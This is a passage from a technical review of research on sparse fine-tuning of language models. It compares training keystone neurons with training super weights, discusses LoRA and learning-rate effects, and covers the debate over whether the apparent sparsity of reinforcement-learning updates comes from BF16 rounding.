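The random positions are the control that Ji and colleagues lacked, and they rule out the explanation that 4,096 scattered parameters are too few. However, Subramanian and colleagues ran this control only once, so its 3.5-point gain over the original model is uncertain. Another of their methods scored 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten runs in a different one. The 38-point gap between random positions and super weights is far too large for such variation to explain.

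The low-rank update in the last row comes from a method called LoRA, which changes a whole matrix W through two much thinner matrices, A and B:

change in W = (α/r) × BA

Here r is the number of columns in B, which was 8, and α sets the strength of the change. Every entry of W can change, but the changes are tied together. Subramanian and colleagues think this coordination is what training on isolated positions lacks. They cite a version of the method that improved mathematical reasoning by training only 13 numbers, which shows that the number of trainable parameters is a poor measure of how much of a network takes part.

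Most of the parameters they call super weights probably aren't super weights in the original sense. Yu and colleagues listed only two for OLMo-1B. When Subramanian and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 texts, only 58 positions ever produced the largest spikes, and nine did so every time. A set of 4,096 must therefore consist mostly of other parameters. These were probably the largest parameters, although the paper is inconsistent about this too.

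### Why the results might differ

The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Keystone neurons | Super weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B |
| Unit | A whole row or column of a matrix | A single parameter |
| Trainable parameters | About 370,000 and 86,000 | 100 to 8,192, or about 36,864 with neighbours |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
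| Random components trained for comparison | No | Yes, in one run |

The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, since training 4,096 random positions worked and training 36,864 positions around super weights did not. Whether training changes whole rows or single entries may matter more. Training a whole row lets a neuron respond to a different combination of inputs, while training one entry can only strengthen or weaken a single connection.

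The learning rate is another likely cause. It was five times higher in the super weight experiment, and a single rate may not suit both super weights and ordinary parameters. The optimizer moves all parameters by roughly similar amounts, but the effect of a move depends on the input that the parameter multiplies:

change in output = change in weight × input

Subramanian and colleagues report that the trained super weights moved by 8.19% on average, or about 0.017. A change of that size shifts the output by 0.017 when the input is 1, but by 1.7 when the input is 100, as it might be at a super weight. The curvature of the error grows with the square of the input, so the same step would add 10,000 times as much error at the larger input. Subramanian and colleagues derive that an ideal optimizer would take a step 100 times smaller in this case, and note that the one they used does not.

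Their evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a small Qwen model, the curvature at suspected super weights averaged 2.48 times that at random positions, but the median was 0.86. When they trained the largest neighbourhood set in OLMo-1B, the training error rose from 2.00 to 201.92, as we would expect if the steps were too large. When they trained only the super weights, the training error fell but the model got much worse at predicting new text, which looks more like severe overfitting. They used the same learning rate throughout, so nobody knows whether a rate 100 times lower would have prevented the collapse.

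Researchers could settle the disagreement by training keystone neurons, super weights and random components in the same model, tuning the learning rate separately for each set. Until then, we can't conclude that super weights are untrainable or that keystone neurons are especially good places to train.

### How many parameters reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can also train a whole model and see which parameters change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, it found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised training.

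They then repeated the training from the start, but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time. In one experiment, the average score on five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% after full training. In another, the score on competition mathematics was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. So training this small set was enough, but they could identify it only by training the whole model first, as with Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets. They also didn't compare it with a random set of the same size.

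The changed parameters were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the layers and matrices, so they don't look like a compact core. The unchanged parameters are also still in use. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a sparse change does not make the resulting model sparse.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that fewer parameters change when the training text is close to what the model would already write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the parameters unchanged in one model, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left under 8% unchanged in another. Reinforcement learning itself may therefore not be the reason many parameters stay unchanged.

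### A dispute about rounding

Later work suggests that much of the sparsity comes from how computers store the parameters. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of parameters receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. Yet about 99% look the same after the step, because models usually run in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value is lost to rounding.

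For a parameter of 0.02, the smallest change visible in BF16 is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, or 26 times too small. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, so the parameter can eventually change, but only if enough steps go in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when the whole process runs at higher precision. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model. The sparsity was weak in the precise copy and appeared when the software converted that copy to BF16.

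Rounding might also explain why different runs change many of the same parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance, and took this as a sign of a consistent subnetwork. But smaller parameters can be changed by smaller updates without the change being rounded away, and the same parameters are small at the start of every run. Some overlap beyond chance would therefore occur even if the training signal were spread over the whole network.

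*The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a more careful count, which allowed for the way rounding depends on a parameter's size, and still found that reinforcement learning changed fewer parameters than supervised training. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised training. In the 36% case, however, it changed nearly two thirds of the model. Miahi and Belilovsky add that reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates, which would by themselves produce fewer visible changes.

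Researchers also disagree about where the changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that the changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning were almost orthogonal at each layer, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Two runs may therefore change many of the same parameters in different ways.

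Counting the parameters that changed may be the wrong way to measure how much a model has learned. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the rank-1 part of the change that reinforcement learning made to each matrix, which is one column multiplied by one row. Such a change is very simple, even though it can alter every parameter in the matrix. Keeping only this part recovered much of the improvement in reasoning. The original model, before reinforcement learning, also came close to the fully trained model's performance when the rank-1 model wrote the first 20 tokens of its answer. This suggests that the original model could already do most of the reasoning, and that the changed parameters may mainly affect how it begins an answer.
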